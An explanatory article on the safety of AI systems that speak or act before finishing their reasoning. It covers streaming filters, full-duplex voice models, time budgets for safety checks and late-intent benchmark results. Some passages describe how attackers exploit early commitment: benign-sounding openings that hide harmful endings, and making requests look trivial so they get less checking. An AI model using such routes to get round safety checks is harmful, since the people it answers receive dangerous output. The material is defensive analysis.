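# Safety of AI systems that answer or act before they have finished reasoning

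## What it means to commit to an output early

An AI system commits to an output when the output reaches a person or the outside world and the system can no longer change it silently. If someone orders a report and collects it an hour later, the system commits at the end, after the model has read the whole request and finished its reasoning and a filter has had time to check the result.

Many products now commit to an output earlier. Chatbots display the beginning of an answer while they generate the rest, voice assistants start talking while a caller is still explaining, and laboratory controllers pick an action because the next step is due. The output might have been different if the system had waited for the full request, reasoned longer or finished a check, and it can be hard or impossible to take back.

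### Why reasoning first means silence first

A language model writes one token at a time, roughly a short word or part of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written, to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and appends it. Later tokens can contradict an earlier one, but in ordinary generation they can't replace it.

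A reasoning model uses the same procedure to write working for itself, its chain of thought, before it answers. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, puts this working at hundreds or thousands of tokens, all of which come out in sequence before the first token of the answer. For spoken assistants, *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) expresses the dependency as a product of two probabilities:

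$$P(R, S \mid A, X) = P(R \mid A, X) \cdot P(S \mid R, A, X)$$

Here A is the user's audio, X any accompanying context, R the reasoning and S the spoken answer. The reasoning depends on all of A, so it can't begin until the user stops talking. Speech depends on all of R, so it can't begin until the reasoning ends. A safety check, which the formula leaves out, adds a further wait.

Time to first token is the delay between the end of a request and the first visible or audible piece of the answer. Published figures under that name can understate the delay, because some services return the reasoning as the model writes it and the timing may stop at the first reasoning token. In its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis therefore defines a separate "time to first answer token" that includes the reasoning. In September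 2026 the company put it at 3.07 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the lowest effort setting and 200.35 seconds on the highest. The model's score on the company's intelligence index rose from 43 to 57 between those settings. In *Decision Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had a median wait over 1,000 requests of 0.28 seconds in its fast configuration and 52 seconds in its thinking one.

### Systems that can't afford the silence

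Streamed chat is the most familiar case. According to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the company's API by default generates the entire output before sending it, while streaming lets an application show the beginning as the model generates the rest. Streaming gets the first word of the answer to the reader sooner, but it doesn't shorten the reasoning that comes before that word.

Voice systems leave less room for error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes two older designs. One used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. The other handled audio in a single model but still waited for silence before replying, so a brief pause could trigger a reply before the user had finished. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, and many times a second it chooses whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt. *One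 Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares it to a telephone rather than a walkie-talkie. Research on these models goes back at least to Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024.

Simultaneous translation requires committing to output early. The system has to speak in one language while the person is still mid-sentence in another, even when the verb comes at the end, as it can in German. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), ChatGPT's previous voice mode couldn't translate in real time because it had to wait for users to finish speaking.

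Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A real-time agent acts while its surroundings keep changing. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studies automated laboratories, where an experiment continues while the model reasons and one kind of reaction has to stop after 35 seconds. If the model answers late, the system takes a preset fallback action, such as rejecting the sample. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of thinking time by testing six models both with a running clock and with a clock that pauses while the model computes. More reasoning effort raised success for all six models when the clock paused, but it became a trade-off against time when the clock kept running.

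By late 2026, systems that answer before they finish reasoning are in commercial use. OpenAI made GPT‑Live the default voice of ChatGPT in July, when more than 150 million people a week were using voice features, including dictation. In September it opened the model to developers for phone work such as restaurant reservations and customer support (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Google followed within days with Gemini 3.8 Live, which speaks 97 languages and runs tools in the background during a conversation, according to *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026).

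### One request on a clock

In a hypothetical example, a model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 1,500 tokens of reasoning, or 30 seconds, to answer a caller's question properly. If the caller tolerates only one second of silence, the model has time for 50 tokens, a thirtieth of what it needs.

The writing speed is realistic. Artificial Analysis measured about 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra and 69 for the fastest setting of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. One second of patience is, if anything, generous. Levinson and Torreira (2015) report in their review, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, that gaps between human speakers average around 200 milliseconds. Experiments show that listeners start to infer an unwelcome answer from gaps of 600 milliseconds or more. In one of the review's examples, a caller asks whether somebody will be in the office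 on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and says "probably not" himself.

Suppose the assistant starts its real answer after one second, while its reasoning continues at full speed until second 30. At 150 words a minute, it will have chosen and spoken about 70 words before the reasoning ends. If a safety check on the opening words takes 0.3 seconds of that first second, the assistant has time for only 35 tokens of reasoning before it starts to answer, instead of 50.

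Real tasks are often less demanding than this. On a test built from simulated medical consultations, *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) reports the best accuracy at around 400 reasoning tokens per turn, or about four seconds, which is still much longer than a normal pause in conversation. A phrase like "let me check that" fills some of the time and commits the system to almost nothing. But Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, concede that GPT‑Live's voice model can't hide an arbitrarily long delay by the reasoning model behind it. The first 50 tokens of a 1,500-token chain are also not guaranteed to contain a usable rough answer, as they would if the model were an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can be stopped at any moment and returns a better answer the longer it has run.

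### Three ways to commit early

A system can commit to an output before it has received the whole request. *When Intent Arrives Late* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the opening "Could you help me draft a news piece about ...", which may continue into something harmless or something the assistant should refuse. A model that starts to help at that point has accepted a request it hasn't fully heard. This can go wrong even when the user is honest, since the last words of a question can change its meaning. A model's guess about the request becomes a commitment only when the model says it. Until then, the model can reason while it listens and discard the guess if the rest of the sentence contradicts it, without the user ever finding out.

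A system can also commit after it has received the whole request but before it has finished reasoning. The audio survey describes Mind-Paced Speaking, a design in which one module starts talking from preliminary thoughts while another keeps refining them. In a related approach, GPT‑Live passes a hard question to a larger model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. The danger is that later reasoning may overturn an answer the system has already given. For example, an assistant might tell a caller that two medicines are safe to take together, then find twenty seconds later that they interact.

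Finally, a system can commit before the safety check is complete, even when the request is clear and the reasoning has finished. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that a check on a streamed answer has to judge fragments, while a check on a user's typed request has the full text. OpenAI warns developers that partial completions may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores it offers with a generated answer arrive only after the full output. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes the choice that operators face with any filter that needs the complete answer. They can send the text immediately and withdraw harmful material only after it has leaked, or they can hold back the whole answer and make every user wait.

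Cloud providers offer filters that check text before the user sees it and filters that check it as it streams. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a guide to Amazon's Bedrock service, describes both. The default, synchronous mode holds each chunk of text until the filter has scanned it. Asynchronous mode sends chunks straight to the user while the filter runs in the background, so a detection blocks only the chunks that come after it. Microsoft has offered a similar asynchronous filter to approved customers, warning that some harmful content may get through before the filter flags it.

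A system can commit to an output before it has received the full input, before it has finished reasoning, or before a check on the output is complete. These are separate decisions, and fixing one does not fix the others. A text chatbot that reads the whole prompt and finishes reasoning can still stream its answer before the check is complete. A full-duplex assistant with a background reasoner and a parallel filter can do all three in one sentence.

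### What can be taken back

An application can delete or replace text already shown on a screen, but that may not help if someone has read or copied it. At 50 tokens a second, text arrives faster than most people read, so a quick deletion may remove some of it before anyone sees it, though an operator can't count on that. AWS doesn't support masking of sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because masking a phone number does little good after it has appeared on a user's screen.

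A system that speaks commits to its words when they are played, not when it generates them. Computers generate audio faster than a loudspeaker plays it, so there is usually some speech that nobody has heard yet, and the system can still change it without the listener noticing. Once the speech has been played, the system can't delete it. It can only stop or add a sentence that contradicts the last one, and the listener then has to keep both in mind with nothing to reread.

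Uberti and Malkani explain that in GPT‑Live voice conversations, the newest message in the transcript is provisional, and its text, timing and even its speaker can change as more audio arrives. The display also tends to keep assistant responses coherent when the user talks over them. Incident investigators should therefore be careful about treating the displayed conversation as a second-by-second account of what the caller heard.

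Actions vary most in how reversible they are. An agent can revert a file edit, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents using its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's own model classified the calls, looking at each in isolation, and 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. The human-in-the-loop figure probably doesn't apply well to real-time agents, since a two-second deadline leaves no time for a person to approve an action.

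Holding back can also be unsafe. In the laboratory example, a late answer triggers the fallback, and rejecting a good sample may be as final as accepting a bad one. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for full-duplex speech models, includes a condition in which the user's intended or ongoing action poses an immediate danger. The model should then interrupt at the earliest appropriate point, before the user has finished speaking.

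### Refusal, attack success and exposure

A refusal is a response in which the system declines a request. A false refusal occurs when the system declines a harmless request or a filter blocks a harmless answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. If evaluators send 200 such requests and 10 get harmful answers, the rate is 5%.

An attack success rate means little without a matching figure for harmless requests, because a system that answers nobody scores a perfect zero. Xiao and colleagues ran into a version of this. They tested speech models on pairs of requests with the same opening and either a harmful or a benign ending, and counted how often each model engaged, meaning that it accepted the request and began to help. With a 1.5-second pause before the ending, a model called FLM-Audio engaged with 18% of harmful requests, down from 46%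 without the pause. That looks like an improvement until one sees the benign half, where engagement fell from 72% to 38%. The model had become less responsive across the board. (Engagement is a looser standard than attack success, since a clarifying question counts and the model needn't finish the task.)

Systems that commit early need one further measure, exposure, which is the amount of harmful output a person receives before the system stops it. If a system produces 50 tokens a second and an asynchronous filter takes one second to classify the output, about 50 tokens get through first. An attack success rate can miss this if evaluators record only whether the system eventually stopped the answer, because a stop after 3 tokens and a stop after 300 both count as blocked. How much that difference matters depends on the content, since a slur is complete in a token or two, while instructions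 for making a weapon may take several hundred.

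## Deciding how long to wait

When a caller asks whether two medicines are safe together, an assistant that reasons for another second is less likely to give a dangerous answer, but the caller waits another second in silence. Computer scientists studied this trade-off in the late 1980s, while building robots and medical decision aids that often had to act before they could finish an ideal calculation. In their theory, a system should keep thinking only while it expects the improvement in its decision to outweigh the harm from the delay.

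To use the theory, a designer needs to know how quickly mistakes become rarer as the system thinks, and how bad a mistake is compared with a second of delay. Both are hard to estimate for a language model, but misjudging how bad a mistake is changes the recommended waiting time fairly little.

### How answers improve with time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm". Its example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available changes with the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it.

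An anytime algorithm suits this job because the robot can stop it whenever an object is about to reach the end. Dean and Boddy also want the robot to be able to suspend and resume it with almost no overhead. A performance profile gives the quality of the answer the algorithm would return after each amount of thinking time.

A safety filter that takes 0.3 seconds to classify a sentence has a one-shot profile, which means it gives no result before then and no improvement afterwards. Other procedures have diminishing returns, meaning each extra second improves the answer by no more than the second before it. Dean and Boddy show that diminishing returns make it easy to divide one processor among several pending decisions. The scheduler gives each small slice of time to the decision that would gain most from it, among those whose deadlines still allow it.

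Most assistants are chains of components that interpret the request, reason about it and check the result. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for controlling systems built from several anytime algorithms. A good profile of how reasoning improves with time isn't enough to decide how long the whole system should take, because more time for reasoning may leave less for the check.

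### Making a fixed-time procedure interruptible

An interruptible algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone stops it. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may have no answer if someone stops it early. A language model told to reason for 400 tokens and then answer is roughly a contract algorithm, since at token 300 it may have written only part of its reasoning.

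In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein described a way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs the algorithm for one second, then restarts it with two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on, keeping the answer from the last run it finished. For any interruption after the first second, that run lasted at least a quarter of the elapsed time.

Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, explain why the worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends: the system has spent the time but doesn't have the result yet. Suppose it has finished *n* runs, the longest of which took 2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds, and is about to finish the next. Dividing the elapsed time by the length of the longest finished run gives

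$$\frac{1+2+4+\dots+2^{n}}{2^{n-1}}=\frac{2^{n+1}-1}{2^{n-1}}=4-\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$$

which is always less than four. If a user interrupts just before second 31, for instance, the system has finished runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and loses nearly all of a 16-second run. Its answer is as good as the one it could have produced in 8 seconds if it had known the deadline.

Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is *b* times as long as the last, the worst-case ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3 and reaches its minimum of 4 at b = 2. Slower growth wastes time on answers that the next run replaces, while faster growth can lose more time in the unfinished run. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) proved that no schedule on one processor has a worst-case ratio below 4.

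Parallel hardware does help. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with *m* processors the best possible ratio is

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four, and it approaches 1 as the number of processors grows. An operator who can run several copies of a model in parallel, each with a different reasoning limit, therefore loses much less to interruptions.

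The factor of four applies to thinking time, and the number of wrong safety decisions can grow by much more. Suppose the chance of a wrong safety decision after *t* seconds is 0.10·e^(−t/2). That chance is 0.18% after eight seconds and 3.7% after two, so a system that loses three quarters of its thinking time makes twenty times as many wrong safety decisions. The construction also provides no answer before the first run finishes. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that no schedule can guarantee any ratio if the interruption may come arbitrarily early, so the system needs a default response to use until the first run finishes.

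Designers who know something about the deadline can avoid part of this loss. If a laboratory controller has to act at second 35, it can run a single contract of just under 35 seconds. For cases where designers know only how likely each deadline is, Zilberstein and his co-authors show how to choose the sequence of runs that gives the best average result. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) also mentions research on interruptions with a grace period, in which the system may finish the run it has started, much as a caller might agree to wait a moment for an answer.

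### What another second is worth

An interruptible system still has to decide when to stop if nobody interrupts it. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a patient in intensive care whose breathing is getting worse. A program is estimating the probability of a condition that needs a costly treatment. Its estimate becomes more precise with time, but the patient is gasping while it runs. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one towards zero as the delay grows. The result, the estimate's value to the patient, rises to a peak and then falls even though the estimate is still improving.

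Horvitz then compares two methods of calculation, one that improves quickly at first and one that ends up more precise. The slower method is better in the original case, but the faster one is better if the patient suddenly deteriorates. For a system with a variable deadline, this suggests keeping a separate quick check for urgent cases, since the first second of a slow check may be of little use. Horvitz adds that under severe time pressure, a stored default can be more useful than anything the program could compute.

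*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines the expected value of computation, in its simplest form, as the expected gain in decision quality minus the added cost of computing. In its example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is put on one she doesn't need, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. If she needs one and doesn't get it, she may have a cardiac arrest. The ventilator becomes the better choice once the probability of respiratory failure passes a threshold.

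More thinking is therefore useful only if it might move the estimate across the threshold. A program whose estimate is already far above the threshold gains nothing by refining it. Similarly, an assistant has little reason to keep checking its answer to a question about train times, because almost no result would change its decision to answer.

Russell and Eric Wefald built the same idea into a program for the board game Othello. The program valued each step of the search by its expected improvement to the final move, and treated each step as though it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they report that the program soundly beat a conventional search while examining significantly fewer positions. They also show that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that a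 system that makes this assumption tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

Suppose a safety check takes three seconds, produces nothing until it finishes, and cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1%. If the penalty is 100 units for a mistake and 1 unit for each second of delay, the check reduces the expected penalty for mistakes by 9 units and adds 3 for delay. A system that looks only one second ahead would find no gain and never start the check. The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this problem by counting the improvement from a computation together with the best continuation after it, minus the penalty for the whole sequence.

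For a profile with diminishing returns, looking one moment ahead is enough. If *L* is the loss from a mistake, *p(t)* the chance of one after *t* seconds of thinking and *c* the cost of a second's delay, the system should keep thinking while

$$-L\,p'(t) > c$$

The left side is the rate at which the expected loss is falling. The system should answer once that rate drops to the rate at which delay adds loss. If the profile has any other shape, the designer has to compare the total loss, including the loss from delay, of stopping now with that of stopping at each later time.

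### A worked example

Let one unit be the cost of keeping a caller waiting for one second, and let the chance of a wrong safety decision be 0.10·e^(−t/2) as before. The expected total cost of answering after *t* seconds is

$$C(t)=0.10\,L\,e^{-t/2}+t$$

The expected loss falls by 0.05·L·e^(−t/2) units per second. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best time to answer:

$$t^{*}=2\ln(0.05\,L)$$

If a mistake costs 100 units, the assistant should think for 3.2 seconds, which is about 160 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second. This reduces the total expected cost from 10 units, the figure for answering immediately, to 5.2. If a mistake costs 1,000 units, the assistant should think for 7.8 seconds, or about 390 tokens, which reduces the total expected cost from 100 units to 9.8. If a mistake costs 20 units or less, the assistant should answer immediately.

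A tenfold increase in the harm from a mistake adds only 4.6 seconds to the time budget, because the budget grows with the logarithm of that harm. Urgency shortens the budget. If the caller's child has just swallowed some tablets and each second of delay does 10 units of harm, a 1,000-unit mistake justifies 3.2 seconds, the same as a 100-unit mistake in an ordinary call.

The figure of 1,000 means that an operator would keep callers waiting for a combined 17 minutes to prevent one mistake. Most operators would presumably accept far more waiting than that to prevent a dangerous answer about medicines. At 100,000 units the formula gives 17 seconds, and at a million it gives 22, so one second is too short whichever value is right.

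Hay and colleagues prove a limit that is useful when nobody has measured the profile. On average, the best policy performs at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the loss incurred by each computation. In the example, perfect information would remove an expected loss of 10 units at the lower stakes and 100 at the higher, so the average thinking time should not exceed 10 or 100 seconds respectively. These limits are loose, but they depend only on the initial error rate, the stakes and the loss from delay. Hay and colleagues also give a case in which the best policy occasionally computes for an arbitrarily long time, so a real-time system needs a hard cap as well as a limit on the average.

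### If the system can take the answer back

So far, a mistake has always cost the full amount. Suppose instead that the assistant answers after *t* seconds, keeps reasoning in the background until it has found nearly every mistake, and corrects itself when it finds one. A correction has a price *r*, which covers the caller's confusion and loss of trust. It works only if it arrives before the caller acts on the answer, which happens with probability *q*. The average cost of a mistake in the first answer is then

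$$K=q\,r+(1-q)\,L$$

and the best time to answer is 2·ln(0.05·K). The table gives this time in seconds for a correction price of 50 units.

| Loss from an uncorrected mistake | No correction possible | Half arrive in time | 90% arrive in time | All arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 units | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 units | 12.4 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 1.8 |

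If every correction arrives in time, how long to wait depends only on the loss caused by making a correction, however high the stakes. If that loss is 20 units or less, the assistant should answer immediately and fix its mistakes afterwards. This is the strongest case for committing early, but it requires almost all corrections to arrive in time. When an uncorrected mistake loses 1,000 units and only half of corrections arrive in time, being able to make them shortens the wait by only 1.3 seconds.

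Designers who want faster answers should therefore make corrections more reliable before trying to reduce the penalty for each one. Compared with the 4.0-second wait in the table, reducing the penalty from 50 units to 10 saves about 0.6 seconds, while raising the share of corrections that arrive in time from 90% to 99% saves 1.8 seconds. An agent that sends an email to a customer belongs in the "no correction possible" column, even if it can send a follow-up message.

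### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation depends on a measured performance profile, and a wrong profile can produce a budget that looks precise but is badly wrong. If the exponent in the example were really −t/4, the chance of a mistake after 7.8 seconds would be 1.4%, seven times the expected 0.2%. Rates this low are also hard to measure, because at 0.2% a test with 1,000 requests produces only about two mistakes.

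A profile is also an average over many requests, and the request at hand may be much harder. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) argue that older methods rely on offline preparation, which limits their accuracy. They propose predicting performance on each problem while the algorithm runs. That might help with unusually hard questions, but a prediction based on the model's own progress could fail when the model grows steadily more certain of a wrong answer.

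The exponential curve is also optimistic because it falls towards zero, while real systems probably make some mistakes that no amount of thinking will remove. Suppose 0.5% of decisions stay wrong however long the model reasons. This doesn't change the best stopping time, because waiting has no effect on those mistakes. But with 100,000 units at stake, they cause an average loss of 500 units per request, far more than any plausible delay would, so the operator has to consider whether the system should answer such requests at all.

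Answers don't always improve with time. Dean and Boddy point out that the world can change while a system deliberates, making its earlier observations obsolete. For example, a laboratory sample may keep reacting, or a caller may add that she is pregnant. The value of the answer then depends on the age of the information as well as the thinking time, so a longer delay can make the answer worse. A reasoning model may also abandon a correct answer as it continues, and saving every provisional answer helps only if the system can tell which one is best. Whether today's models behave like anytime algorithms is an empirical question.

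The most problematic assumption for safety is that the system knows the stakes before it starts thinking. The system may need several seconds of reasoning to notice that one of two harmless-sounding medicines is a blood thinner. Reasoning about how long to think doesn't solve this, because that also takes time. Horvitz recognises the danger of an infinite regress and concludes that designers have to impose limits based on experience or rules of thumb.

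Underestimating the stakes tenfold raises the expected loss more than overestimating them tenfold, which is a good reason to guess high when unsure. If the assistant treats a 1,000-unit question as a 100-unit one, it answers after 3.2 seconds and the expected loss is 23.2 units instead of 9.8, an increase of 13.4. If it treats a 100-unit question as a 1,000-unit one, the expected loss rises from 5.2 units to 8.0, an increase of 2.8.

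Guessing high about the stakes of a request also gives some protection against deliberate misuse. Someone who wants a harmful answer has good reason to make the request sound trivial. If trivial-sounding requests get almost no checking time, the component that estimates the stakes becomes the easiest part of the system to attack.

### Setting a time budget

The following procedure uses rough numbers throughout, which is usually good enough because the budget depends on their logarithms.

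1. Sort requests and actions into a few classes by the worst plausible mistake. For each class, ask how many seconds of users' waiting the operator would accept to prevent one such mistake, and use that as *L*. Put unclear cases in the higher class.
2. Measure the profile for each class. Run the system on labelled requests with its thinking time cut off at, say, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and record how often it makes the wrong safety decision. Include requests from people who are trying to disguise what they want.
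3. Estimate what share of mistakes the system would correct before anyone acted on them, and what a correction costs. For an action that nobody can undo, set the share to zero.
4. Find the stopping time with the lowest expected cost. If the profile has jumps, as it will when a filter returns its result all at once, compare the times just after each jump.
5. Compare this time with the longest delay the situation allows. If the budget doesn't fit, use a faster check, say something that commits the system to nothing, decline, or take a safe fallback action. Shortening the budget without changing the output just accepts the extra mistakes.
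6. Let the system revise the budget while it reasons. It should extend the time, up to a hard cap, when it finds a sign of danger, and stop early when no likely result would change its decision.

If the loss for the caller with the two medicines is 100,000 units, each correction counts as a loss of 50, and 90% of corrections arrive in time, the formula gives a wait of 12.4 seconds. The caller will tolerate only about one second of silence, so the assistant can say "let me check that" within the first second, but it shouldn't say anything about whether the medicines are safe together until it has reasoned for the full 12.4 seconds.

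## Responding before the request is complete

The time budget for answering the caller with two medicines starts when she finishes her question. A full-duplex assistant can start talking before that, and extra reasoning can't supply the words she hasn't said. If her question will end with "and I'm pregnant", the assistant has to wait for those words, guess them, or say something that will be fine whether or not she is pregnant.

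People who build simultaneous translation systems have worked the longest on the choice between waiting for the full input and starting early. If their systems wait for the end of every sentence, the listener falls behind the speaker. Some systems that display text revise it later, but a system that speaks can only add to what it has already said (Papi, Polák and colleagues, 2024, *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?*).

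### Waiting a fixed number of words

A simultaneous translation system repeatedly chooses between two actions. It can read, which means waiting for another word from the speaker, or write, which means adding a word to the translation. The simplest way to choose is the wait-k rule, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, introduced. The system reads *k* words and then writes one word for each new word it reads. By the time it writes word *t* of the translation, it has read

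$$g(t)=\min(k+t-1,\ |x|)$$

words of a sentence that is |x| words long.

One of their examples is a Chinese sentence whose words, in order, mean "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". A wait-2 system reads two words and writes "Pres.", reads a third and writes "Bush", then reads a fourth and writes "met". The Chinese verb is the seventh word, so the system has guessed it. It guesses correctly because many sentences in its training data start by saying where someone is and turn out to be about a meeting. Without guessing, the system would have to stay five words behind.

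The same behavior produces fluent errors. In another example, US authorities "feel concern" about a missing Saudi reporter. A wait-3 system wrote "concerned" after reading eight of the ten Chinese words, before it had reached either "feel" or "concern". When Ma and colleagues changed the last word to one meaning "dissatisfied", the system produced the same translation, which was now wrong. A wait-5 system read the last word before it had to translate it, and got the sentence right.

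Human evaluators counted these guesses in 100 sentences for each language pair. From German to English, the wait-3 system guessed at least one word in 44% of sentences, and 26% of the guessed words were right. The wait-7 system guessed in 8% of sentences, and 60% of the guessed words were right. Four more words of delay therefore reduced wrong guesses from about 3.3% of all words to 0.24%, though the 0.24% figure is based on very few guesses.

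No fixed delay suits every sentence. Ma and colleagues give an English sentence that ends "since the founding of new china", a phrase that Chinese grammar puts near the beginning. Their wait-3 system wrote "in recent years" instead. They conclude that a good rule would have the system wait until the end of this sentence, though waiting that long would be far too slow for most others.

### Deciding word by word

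An adaptive rule uses what the speaker has said so far to decide whether to read or write. *Simultaneous Translation Policies* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) bases the decision on the model's confidence. The system finds the most likely next word of the translation, writes it if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise keeps reading. The threshold falls as the system gets further behind the speaker. At the maximum lag, which was ten words in the experiments, the system writes the most likely word however low its probability.

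On a Chinese-to-English test, the best version of the early-starting system stayed about 8 words behind the source and scored 40.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A system that waited for whole sentences lagged by about 30 words and scored 40.7, so most of its waiting did little to improve the translation by this measure.

Copying this rule into an assistant would be risky, because a model can be confident about words it has no evidence for. Most requests that begin "could you help me draft a news piece about" presumably end harmlessly, so a model that has received only the opening can be confident that this one will too. Someone with a harmful request can choose that opening for this reason. The maximum lag is also a problem, because it forces the model to guess when it has waited longest and is still unsure.

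Other translation systems rely more on evidence than on confidence. *Information-Transport-based Policy for Simultaneous Translation* (2022) describes a rule that decides when to translate based on how much information the system has received from the source. He, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SimulS2ST-Omni*, build the evidence requirement into the training data. They match each translated word to a source word and schedule it no earlier than when the speaker finishes that source word, so the model gets little practice at guessing.

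The equivalent rule for an assistant is to accept a request only after hearing the words that determine whether it is acceptable. This is hard to apply because, although a translator can match words across two languages, nobody can know in advance which word of a live request will matter.

### Measuring the delay

The usual measure of delay in this field is average lagging, which Ma and colleagues introduced alongside wait-k:

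$$AL=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\left(g(t)-\frac{t-1}{r}\right)$$

Here *r* is the number of translated words per source word, and τ is the position of the first translated word that the system writes after reading the whole source sentence. The formula compares the number of source words the system has read with the number that a translator perfectly in step with the speaker would have read. The sentence about Bush and Putin has seven words in both languages, so *r* is 1. The wait-2 system is two words behind at each of the first six translated words, so its average lagging is 2. A system that waits for the full sentence has an average lagging of 7.

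Average lagging rewards guessing, which matters for safety. The formula gives "met" a delay of two words, although the system wrote it before the speaker reached the verb. *All In Good Time* (2026) shows that a widely used successor can assign some words negative delays, which lowers the overall figure. It proposes comparing the system with an ideal one that writes each word as soon as the matching source words have arrived, and giving no credit for anything earlier. Comparing voice assistants by response time alone also rewards guessing, because an assistant that answers before the question is finished will look faster than one that listens to the end.

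The formula also leaves out computing time. *SimulMT to SimulST* (2020) introduced a version that includes it. When He and colleagues included computing time, the delay of their speech-to-speech system grew by about 2 seconds on average. LiveInterpret 2.0, a closed-source competitor, also moved out of the low-latency range when they included its computing time. In one configuration that processed speech a second at a time, He and colleagues' system needed 1.86 seconds of computing for every second of speech, so it would fall further behind the longer somebody talked. A safety check also takes computing time, which a delay measured only in words would leave out.

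Tests can also make it too easy for a system to know when the speaker has finished. Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Late Than Never* that standard tests cut recordings into sentences beforehand and let the system complete its translation instantly when each recording ends. A live system has to work out that the sentence is over, which takes about half a second in their example. More than 80% of the 110 papers in the 2024 survey used speech cut up in advance.

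Pauses make it harder to tell when a request is complete. *Does Simultaneous Speech Translation need Simultaneous Models?* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in systems that estimate the number of spoken words from elapsed time. If the speaker pauses, such a system counts the silence as words and has to write something without having heard anything new. A voice assistant that treats silence as the end of a request can make a similar mistake, with worse consequences than a bad translation.

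### When the purpose of a request comes late

Xiao and colleagues built LateIntent-Bench to test this, and the FLM-Audio result described earlier comes from the same benchmark. It contains 98 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share an opening, and the harmful versions cover ten categories of behaviour.

Xiao and colleagues synthesised each request as a single recording, then inserted 0, 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds of silence after the opening. The four versions have the same words and voice and differ only in when the purpose becomes clear. The researchers played each of the resulting 98 × 2 × 4 = 784 recordings to all four full-duplex models tested (PersonaPlex, Moshi, FLM-Audio and NVIDIA's VoiceChat-11B), for a total of 3,136 sessions, and kept each session running for 15 seconds after the request.

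The premature response rate is the share of sessions in which the model starts speaking before the revealing words begin:

$$PRR=\Pr[t_{\text{onset}}<t_{\text{reveal}}]$$

The harmful engagement rate is the share of harmful requests that the model begins to help with, and the benign engagement rate is the share of harmless requests that it begins to help with. If the harmful rate rises while the benign rate stays level, the model has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

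| Model | Pause before the reveal | Premature responses | Harmful engagement | Benign engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | none | 0% | 60.2% | 99.0% |
| PersonaPlex | 1.5 s | 64.3% | 73.5% | 100% |
| Moshi | none | 4.1% | 31.6% | 61.2% |
| Moshi | 1.5 s | 35.7% | 42.9% | 59.2% |
| FLM-Audio | none | 0% | 45.9% | 72.4% |
| FLM-Audio | 1.5 s | 96.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% |
| VoiceChat-11B | none | 0% | 3.1% | 76.5% |
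| VoiceChat-11B | 1.5 s | 41.8% | 12.2% | 80.6% |

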